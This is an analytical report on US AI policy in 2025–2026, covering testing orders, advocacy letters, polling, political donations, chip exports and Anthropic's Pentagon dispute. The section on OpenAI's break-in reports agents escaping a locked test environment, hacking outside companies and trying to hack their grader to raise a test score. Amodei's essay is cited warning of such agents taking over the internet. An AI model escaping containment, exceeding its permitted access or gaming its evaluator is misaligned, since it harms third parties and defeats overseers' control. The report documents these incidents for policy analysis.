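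Other advocates wanted to slow the technology itself. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a July plan for an agreement among the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The plan's supporters hoped to stretch progress that might otherwise take a year over about a decade.

A voluntary testing programme is a partial success for people who wanted compulsory tests, but it achieves almost nothing for those who wanted an international slowdown.

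### Mythos and the official reaction

Because Mythos was so good at hacking, Anthropic did not release it to the public in April. It gave the model to about 50 companies, including financial institutions and makers of widely used software, so they could fix their systems first. When Anthropic proposed raising the number to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power left to serve the government, but the company said it did.

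The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. The administration was still defending in court its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so some officials were removing the company's models from government while others were trying to get agencies access to the newest one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response. Officials told The New York Times that they were considering an executive order to create a working group on oversight, and perhaps a formal review of new models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further and suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him publicly, saying Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies also fought over who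 should test the models.

Platformer attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos model. Platformer's author discloses a fiancé who works at Anthropic, but Kahn also traces the proposed order to the model's debut. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed on 5 May to let CAISI test their models, before any of the year's prominent open letters had appeared.

### The letter from Trump's supporters

On 15 May Humans First sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatories. Steve Bannon was the best known, and around three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The signatories compared frontier AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and warned that models could help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They also objected to "unelected elites"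 experimenting on the public.

Bannon summed up the demand in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026): "we must have mandatory testing and government approval." Axios added that even officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea of approval.

Some of the signatories were professional advocates. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The letter is therefore good evidence that organised risk advocates had found allies in Trump's coalition, but weaker evidence of a spontaneous revolt among his voters.

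The letter's effect on the policy that followed is hard to find. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) notes that the letter came after the companies had agreed to give the government early access. Trump postponed the executive order three days after Axios published the letter, following telephone calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The order he signed on 2 June was still voluntary and cut the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30, so the terms moved away from what Bannon and Kremer wanted. Their letter may have made it harder for Trump to abandon the order, but the only evidence is that he signed it 18 days after they wrote.

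### OpenAI's break-in and the employees' letter

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself.

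A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

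The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and offered to work with the government and other laboratories, in a statement that appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

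This made it harder to dismiss fear of AI as coming from outsiders who did not understand the technology. The argument about motives remained unsettled, because the companies' employees and executives also stand to gain or lose from any rules.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

By early September Pachocki had gone further, writing that no laboratory understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. A few days later an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety.

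On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was OpenAI's break-in, in which the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

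Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he arrived at that time frame. He acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe.

He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were too weak then to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying them for signs of danger to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

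Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

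Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Sacks called the alarm a political ploy by the largest companies and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

Critics on the left objected instead to letting the industry police itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, and also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

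Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House accord, with its outside audits and board reviews. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that the warnings from AI executives were irritating politicians of both parties in October. Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". John Curtis, another Republican senator, said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" as it tried to win over the public. Democratic congressman Ro Khanna said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe.

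Anthropic had also damaged its standing with officials. Amodei attended the September gathering with Trump without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and the public a day later. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

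Anthropic then proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed. The bill defined an AI catastrophe as one that killed at least 50 people. One of Anthropic's senior policy officials soon backed away from parts of the bill. Some state laws also define catastrophe by a number of deaths, but the episode made the company look unreliable to people it was trying to persuade.

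### The November proposals and Sacks's reply

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for federal legislation on frontier AI. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and wider control of the pace of development.

According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Anthropic was already following a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. It had also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. But Amodei thought only a law could bind every company. He still opposed a halt to AI development,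 partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

Other AI leaders made similar appeals at about the same time. Altman and Greg Brockman, a main funder of Leading the Future, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for each company to prove its safeguards before passing the next limit. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact on human control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

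Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He wrote that audits and assessments were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab with a single family of models. He also wrote that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

As with California's SB 53, Sacks's objection depends on who would have to comply. A law limited to frontier developers, as Amodei proposed, would not require an audit of a business that adapts a small model. The objection would be stronger if Congress set a low threshold, which some safety advocates would want because anyone can download and modify a small model with few safeguards. Exempting small models would avoid most of the objection but would not address the risks they pose.

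Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had received a chilly reception outside Anthropic. That describes Sacks's reaction better than the other companies'. VandeHei and Allen judge Amodei's influence more harshly, writing that eleven weeks after his September essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

### What the polls measured

Advocates used polls to tell the White House that Republican voters agreed with them. On 22 May the Future of Life Institute published a poll finding that 79% of Republican voters favoured government tests of AI before its release. Kahn's report on the poll does not give the sample size or the exact question.

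Americans for Responsible Innovation published the full wording of its Morning Consult survey in *National Tracking Poll* (2026). The AI Policy Institute surveyed voters of all parties for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). All three groups already wanted stricter rules when they commissioned their polls.

Several organisations without a campaign to promote also polled people about AI. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

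| Sponsor and source | Sample | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, in Kahn | Republican voters; released 22 May 2026 | Government tests before release | 79% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, in Kahn | Same poll | Government power to block models that threaten national security | 87% in favour |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 750 Republican voters, 8–10 May | A plan Trump "is considering" for national-security tests before release | 76% support, 12% oppose |
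| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Same poll | Tests required by law, voluntary company tests, or no testing standards | 71%, 17%, 12% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | National-security tests of the most capable models | 59% support |
| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Fox News, in Balara | 1,002 registered voters, 15–18 May | Put the public interest or innovation first | 80% to 19%; among Republicans, 77% chose the public interest |
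| AP-NORC, in Scripps News | US adults, September | Pace of AI development | 64% say too fast |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, in Political Wire | US adults, October | AI's effect on society | 57% bad, 42% good |

The independent polls also show a broad wish for caution, so that finding does not depend on the advocates' polling. But their questions differ from the advocates', and none of the independent results in the table measures support for pre-release tests. The Fox News finding comes closest to confirming that Republicans want safeguards. In the same poll, however, slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility for dealing with AI regulation to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%).

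Wording affected the results of the sponsored polls. Morning Consult told Republicans that Trump was considering the testing plan, which probably led some of his supporters to back it. In another of its questions, respondents chose between a review like the one for new medicines, compulsory government approval, and "neither". Counting everyone who chose one of the first two as a supporter of strict rules would put support at 91%, but anyone who wanted milder rules had to pick "neither".

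The AI Policy Institute found that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of its question, and acknowledged that the size of the majority depends on how the pollster asks. The lowest figure was for national-security tests, the policy closest to what the White House adopted. The AI Policy Institute (2026) mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks in that question before asking for an opinion, so even the 59% support came after some prompting.

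People also find the opposing case persuasive when they hear it. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland showed 1,202 adults arguments against regulation, such as the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 59% and 69% found each argument convincing. The researchers still concluded that the public was more wary of unconstrained AI than of government regulation.

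That survey took place in the weeks after Trump published his action plan. Navigator Research, a progressive group, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% of Americans polled wanted more AI regulation, up six points from December 2025. A majority already wanted more oversight while the administration was loosening it, so public opinion alone cannot explain why policy changed in the spring of 2026.

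One reason may be that few people base their vote on AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Although 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A politician could ignore such voters' concerns about AI with little electoral risk.

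People can also be uneasy about AI without supporting the risk advocates. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) attributes the growing hostility to worries about jobs, electricity bills, the environment and the enrichment of the wealthy. In an AP-NORC poll on government priorities, eight in ten adults wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Those worries gave the White House a political problem, but testing AI for hacking ability does not address most of them.

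### Whether Mythos would have been enough

Security officials had their own reasons, apart from AI risk advocacy, to care about a model that was good at breaking into computers. The NSA looks for software flaws and CISA defends against people who exploit them, so both would want early access to Mythos whatever they thought about human extinction. They were reacting to the model weeks before Bannon signed anything.

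The June order focuses only on hacking ability, which also fits the agencies' concerns better than the advocates'. Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for tests on weapons development too, and Humans First had put bioweapons first in its list of dangers. If their arguments had shaped the order, its definition of a covered model would probably mention biology.

But hacking ability does not fully explain how officials behaved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet Kahn reports that the government scrutinised OpenAI's plans to widen access far less closely. Anthropic's public warning or its quarrel with the Pentagon may explain the difference. In either case, the way a company presented its model affected the official response.

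If Anthropic counts as part of the movement, its decision to restrict Mythos is the best evidence that risk advocacy influenced policy. A developer less worried about catastrophe might have released the model, and officials might have learned what it could do only from an attack. The government would probably still have acted, but perhaps more harshly and with less time to repair vulnerable systems.

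Earlier advocacy had also left officials with an institute they could use. CAISI had inherited staff, methods and two testing agreements from the Biden years, and could sign three more within a month of the Mythos announcement. If Trump had closed the institute in 2025 instead of renaming it, the spring response would have been slower. More of the credit for the institute's readiness belongs to people who worked on AI policy in 2023 than to the open letters of 2026.

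Advocacy explains more of what happened in the autumn. Fear of hackers is not an obvious reason for outside audits of a company's control over its own models, or for a board committee that reviews them. On 12 September, Amodei had asked for outsiders to be placed inside the laboratories, and he later cited the accord as recommending similar steps. OpenAI's break-in gave officials their own reason to worry about control, so the timing alone cannot show who persuaded whom. Still, the companies' leaders were present and had just asked publicly for some of what they signed.

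### What the advocates got

| Request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Humans First) | Companies may submit models voluntarily |
| Government approval of dangerous models (Humans First) | The June order rules out reading it as authority for licensing |
| A permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | CAISI tests by agreement and cannot penalise a company |
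| Government help with tools to slow AI development (company employees) | The accord sets no limit on pace |
| Evaluators inside every frontier company (Amodei) | Anthropic has begun; the accord provides for outside auditors whom the companies choose |
| International coordination (Amodei and others) | An incident hotline with China, but no agreement on pace |
| Legal limits on AI that improves itself (Amodei) | Congress has passed no such law |

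The government took up the issues advocates raised far more readily than the remedies they proposed. By the end of 2026, its agenda included testing, loss of control and talks with China, but nearly every measure left the final decision to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, describes the accord as a bet that the industry can largely police itself, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans lacked trust in AI executives. In the Morning Consult survey, 82% of Republican voters had agreed that companies developing powerful AI should not be allowed to police themselves.

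Advocates could not find out how the voluntary system worked. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September, asking him to publish the framework for testing frontier models. The letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), had an unusually wide range of signatories, including the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute as well as Public Citizen, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

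The signatories accepted that officials might need to keep parts of the framework secret for national security. They wanted its standards, requirements and procedures published, partly so that Congress could use them in writing a law. They also warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could enable regulatory capture, which Sacks had accused Anthropic of. Granting the request would have placed no new duty on any developer, but five weeks later the administration had not published the framework.

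## Did money come before the White House decisions, and did it change them?

A donation could have influenced a decision only if it was made or promised beforehand. Otherwise, it can only be a reward or an investment in the next decision. Dates can therefore rule out some claims about AI money, but they cannot prove any, because donors also give to officials who already intend to do what the donors want. Four decisions by Trump's White House have enough dated evidence to check: the repeal of Biden's order, the withdrawal of a reporting rule for AI developers, the loosening of chip export limits, and the testing order that Trump cancelled and then signed in 2026.

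### The repeal of Biden's order

On 2 December 2023, at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Trump promised to cancel Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed less than five weeks earlier. In the same speech, he promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

The best-known technology donors of 2024 were not yet backing Trump when he made his promise in the winter of 2023–24. Sacks spent much of 2023 promoting other candidates, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and did not hold his fundraiser for Trump until June 2024. Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, and Andreessen and Horowitz followed three days later. Their dinner with Trump at his New Jersey golf club was that same summer, so nothing they said there can have led to the promise.

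The Republican platform committee adopted the promise on 8 July 2024, after Sacks's fundraiser but before the other three men declared their support. Trump had talked about censorship in Iowa, but the committee also objected that the order held back innovation, which was the investors' main complaint. Donors may have encouraged this addition, but free-market groups had made the same complaint from the start, and there is no public evidence that a donor supplied the wording.

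Of the four decisions, money explains the repeal least, because partisanship is enough to explain it. On his first day Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's orders, including several on immigration and racial equity that no AI company was lobbying against. Money had more chance to influence what came next, because the repeal left open who would write the new policy and whom they would consult. Trump settled those questions after the inaugural gifts had arrived and with Sacks in the White House.

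### The reporting rule and The Lever's timeline

The Lever, an investigative news site, has made the most specific accusation about a single decision. In September 2026 its reporter Freddy Brewster compared the history of the Commerce Department's reporting rule with a list of donations to Trump's super PAC, and described the result as "money in, regulations out". Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) summarises the investigation. The rule would have required developers of the largest models to report regularly on their work, and federal officials had argued that it was needed to prevent dangerous accidents.

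The table combines the dates in Raw Story's account with Trump's two orders of January 2025.

| Date | The rule | Gifts to MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes it | |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order (20 January) and tells officials to review everything that followed from it (23 January) | $5 million from Tools for Humanity |
| March 2025 | | $9 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
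| June 2025 | | $5 million from Elon Musk |
| September 2025 | | $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman |
| December 2025 | The department withdraws it from its regulatory agenda | |

The four gifts total $44 million, of which only the first $5 million could have come before the January orders. The other $39 million came after the president had rejected the policy behind the rule. A timeline that omits the orders is more suggestive, because the rule appears to last for more than a year while the gifts accumulate, then end less than three months after the largest one.

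Repealing Biden's order did not legally end the proposed rule. The department had based it on the Defense Production Act, which was still in force, and had used that law for decades to survey other industries. Officials who wanted the reports could still have finished the rule, but they would have been defying the new president's instructions. Proposed rules can also stay on an agency's agenda long after work on them has stopped, and the government publishes that agenda only about twice a year, so the December 2025 entry may have recorded a decision that officials had made months earlier.

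The Lever also reviewed documents showing that AI companies had campaigned against the rule, although the same companies now say they have always welcomed federal regulation. The documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted in 2024 and 2025. But Raw Story quotes no official who connects the withdrawal with a gift or a company's request. The accusation would be much stronger if Commerce staff had still been working on the rule in the summer of 2025 and had stopped after the Brockmans gave their $25 million.

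Dropping the rule left the department with no pending requirement that every large developer describe its models and safety tests. When Anthropic disclosed Mythos's hacking ability four months later, the department had to ask for voluntary agreements instead. This suited the companies, whether or not their money had influenced the decision to drop the rule.

### Chip exports and Nvidia

Money seems a more plausible explanation for the decisions on chip exports. Nvidia had a great deal at stake, its chief executive Jensen Huang had easy access to the president, and policy repeatedly moved in the company's favour. But the government also acted against Nvidia within days of a fundraising dinner that Huang attended.

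In its last days the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, officials wanted to keep the chips from adversaries and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia attacked the rule immediately, in a statement that praised Trump's first-term policies. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would scrap the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one.

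By then, Nvidia and several other technology companies had each given $1 million to the inauguration. Diplomacy could also explain the timing. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, starting a tour on which he promoted large AI projects in Gulf states that the rule would have constrained. Sacks's argument for selling more chips abroad also supported dropping the rule.

Policy on sales to China was less consistent. In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a seat. On 9 April NPR reported that the White House had afterwards dropped a plan to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. The dinner appeared to have bought the change, but Nvidia later told investors that the government had informed it on 9 April that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The company expected the decision to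 cost it as much as $5.5 billion.

In July, after Huang met Trump again, Nvidia said the government would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In December, he allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department changed its rules to match in January 2026.

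These shares of revenue are far larger than Nvidia's known political gifts. On $1 billion of H200 sales, Nvidia would owe $250 million, 250 times what it gave to the inauguration. Trump was charging for permission to sell, which fits McChesney's idea of rent extraction better than the idea that Nvidia bought the policy cheaply.

The promised replacement for Biden's rule came close to publication in early 2026. The Commerce Department sent a draft to other agencies in late February. It would have required companies to get American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In that respect the draft went further than Biden's rule, which had largely exempted close allies.

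The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after a notice of it appeared on a government website. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* called this the administration's latest "backpedaling" and quoted an official who said the rule had only ever been a draft. The government gave no reason. The rule would have considerably restricted Nvidia, but also cloud companies and every foreign government that wanted chips, so the withdrawal alone doesn't prove that Nvidia was responsible.

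Huang's access probably affected policy on China. He could put Nvidia's case directly to a president who likes making deals, while Sacks made much the same case inside the White House. But Nvidia's known gifts were no larger than those of companies that got less. The licence requirement of April 2025 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a seat at dinner decided the policy.

### The testing order that Trump cancelled on 21 May

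The role of personal access is better documented in the dispute over the testing order, because many of the people involved talked to reporters. By mid-May 2026 officials had spent weeks negotiating the text, with extensive input from the industry. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support.

Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order. According to a Washington Post report, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the staff secretary Will Scharf briefed him that week. Sacks told them he could live with the order but wanted to shorten the time for which companies would share their models.

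On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. That night Sacks began raising objections. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling the officials in charge, and the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Some guests were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks had "derailed it".

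According to the Post, Sacks told Trump that reviews could slow innovation and end the US lead over China. He thought companies would in practice need the government's permission even for small updates, and that a later administration could abuse the system. The officials who had drafted the order replied that minor updates would not have to wait and that the order would not bind a future president. Their second answer missed part of his point, because a later president would find it much easier to make testing compulsory once agencies had built a system for it.

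Press accounts also gave Musk and Mark Zuckerberg a role, but the evidence is weaker. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that both men had warned Trump about the order. But the Post's own chronology puts their calls later on Thursday afternoon. Musk said he still did not know what the order contained and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

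Semafor reported that Musk and others had appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. That could be true even if neither man reached Trump in time. The evidence for Sacks's call is strong, but the effect of the other two is uncertain.

Donations do not predict who won that day. OpenAI supported the order, and its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given MAGA Inc. $25 million eight months earlier. Sacks had personally given far less, though he had hosted a large fundraiser. Musk, who had spent far more than anyone else, says he did not know what was in the order. Because the Brockmans were also funding Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation, Trump had little reason to read their gift as a request for more testing.

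Trump may also have needed little persuading. One person told reporters that he "just hates regulation" and saw the order as something the "doomers" wanted. Trump himself said the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks's call may have succeeded because it gave Trump a reason to do what he was already inclined to do. Sacks's access would still have mattered, because nobody with the opposite view was on the phone that morning.

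### How the order came back

Trump signed the order 12 days later. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits officials Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Cairncross with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped them by telling the administration that their models were only becoming more powerful, so it could not put off a decision forever. Aides worked through the weekend. Wiles and Bessent met with others at the White House on Monday 1 June, Sacks joined by phone, and Trump approved the order that night.

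Bessent had another reason to want the order. He hoped to discuss a similar arrangement with China, but those talks had been on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy.

The lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences in its comparison, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The testing period fell from 90 days to 30, and agencies would consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, instead of going straight to the director.

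Some companies had asked Trump to cut the maximum by 76 days, to 14. He cut it by 60 days, to 30, which was about four-fifths of the reduction they wanted. This was a real gain for developers, who lose sales and ground to competitors while they hold back a finished model. But the testing process was otherwise unchanged and remained voluntary.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vance, called the result a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. BGR lobbies for business clients, so it had no obvious reason to play down an industry victory.

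The signed order was closest to what Wiles and Bessent had wanted. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* relays Politico's description of three camps in the administration. Sacks wanted as little restriction as possible, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos, and Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look at their models voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final text, and Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right".

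One phone call delayed the policy by 12 days and probably helped shorten the testing period. The policy still went ahead because people who saw the president every week continued to want it and could cite Mythos as a reason.

Sacks's warning about compulsory reviews proved partly right within the month, when the government held back new Anthropic and OpenAI models. But officials used existing export-control powers against Anthropic, not the June order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted in May that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach. Their prediction fits these events at least as well as Sacks's because, although the order had been issued by then, agencies had not yet written the procedures.

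### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon counts against the view that AI companies get what they want from Trump. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later insisted on terms allowing any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI was not reliable enough for such weapons and that it made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

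On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk. Governments normally reserve that label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. The label stops military contractors from using the supplier's products in Pentagon work, so it threatened more of Anthropic's business than the lost contract did.

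Courts have disagreed about the government's motives and powers. In August a federal court in California found that a related designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

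The episode counts against the idea that the AI industry as a whole controlled the White House, but it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that companies which paid Trump did better than companies which did not. Anthropic had given $50,000 to the inauguration, a twentieth of what its main competitors gave. About two weeks before Hegseth's announcement, it said it was giving $20 million to Public First, whose candidates often opposed the administration's AI policy. OpenAI, whose president was one of MAGA Inc.'s largest donors, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment.

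OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording on lawful use and relied on existing law and technical safeguards to enforce its limits, while Anthropic wanted its own restrictions in the contract. That difference is enough to explain why only one negotiation succeeded, without assuming politics or personal dislike. It does not explain why the Pentagon went beyond ending Anthropic's contract and tried to cut the company off from other contractors.

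### Limits on releases in the summer of 2026

The June 2026 restrictions on new models are a better test because they affected OpenAI, which was led by a major donor and had supported the June order.

According to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), executives who had backed Trump because he promised deregulation told Politico that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some of them would have welcomed a return to Biden's approach. They had reason to regret the change, since Biden's reporting requirement had let companies set their own release dates.

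The government still treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, making a request to OpenAI but issuing a legal order to Anthropic. Adam Thierer, whose free-market colleagues had welcomed Vance's speech in Paris, blamed politics. He wrote in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". Officials also had a security reason for acting in June, since another company had apparently warned them about the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Security and hostility could both have played a part, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

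Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the policy as a series of interventions against particular companies, with few published standards. This makes access to officials more valuable. A company's lawyers cannot look up a standard that is secret or does not exist, so the company has to ask an official what it must do. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the legal nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework for reviewing models.

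### Access, shared interests and the size of gifts

OpenAI's difficult summer suggests that the size of gifts did not decide policy. The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That money did not settle an argument in the Oval Office, and it could not be expected to, because most of it was for races for Congress and state office.

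The interests of the industry as a whole explain little more, because the companies often wanted different things. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the testing order that Sacks opposed. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, while Anthropic wanted tighter limits. Anyone who attributes a decision to "the industry" therefore has to show which part of it prevailed and why. Where the companies agreed, as in preferring voluntary rules to binding ones, Trump nearly always gave them what they wanted, but he had promised lighter regulation before most of them supported him.

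Personal access better explains the timing and details of decisions. The clearest example is the White House accord of September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping and then drafted it. If the report is right, the head of a regulated company wrote the text by which the government would judge him. Critics have shown nothing as direct about the drafting of Trump's 2025 orders. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign, so Zuckerberg's access did not guarantee his peers' agreement.

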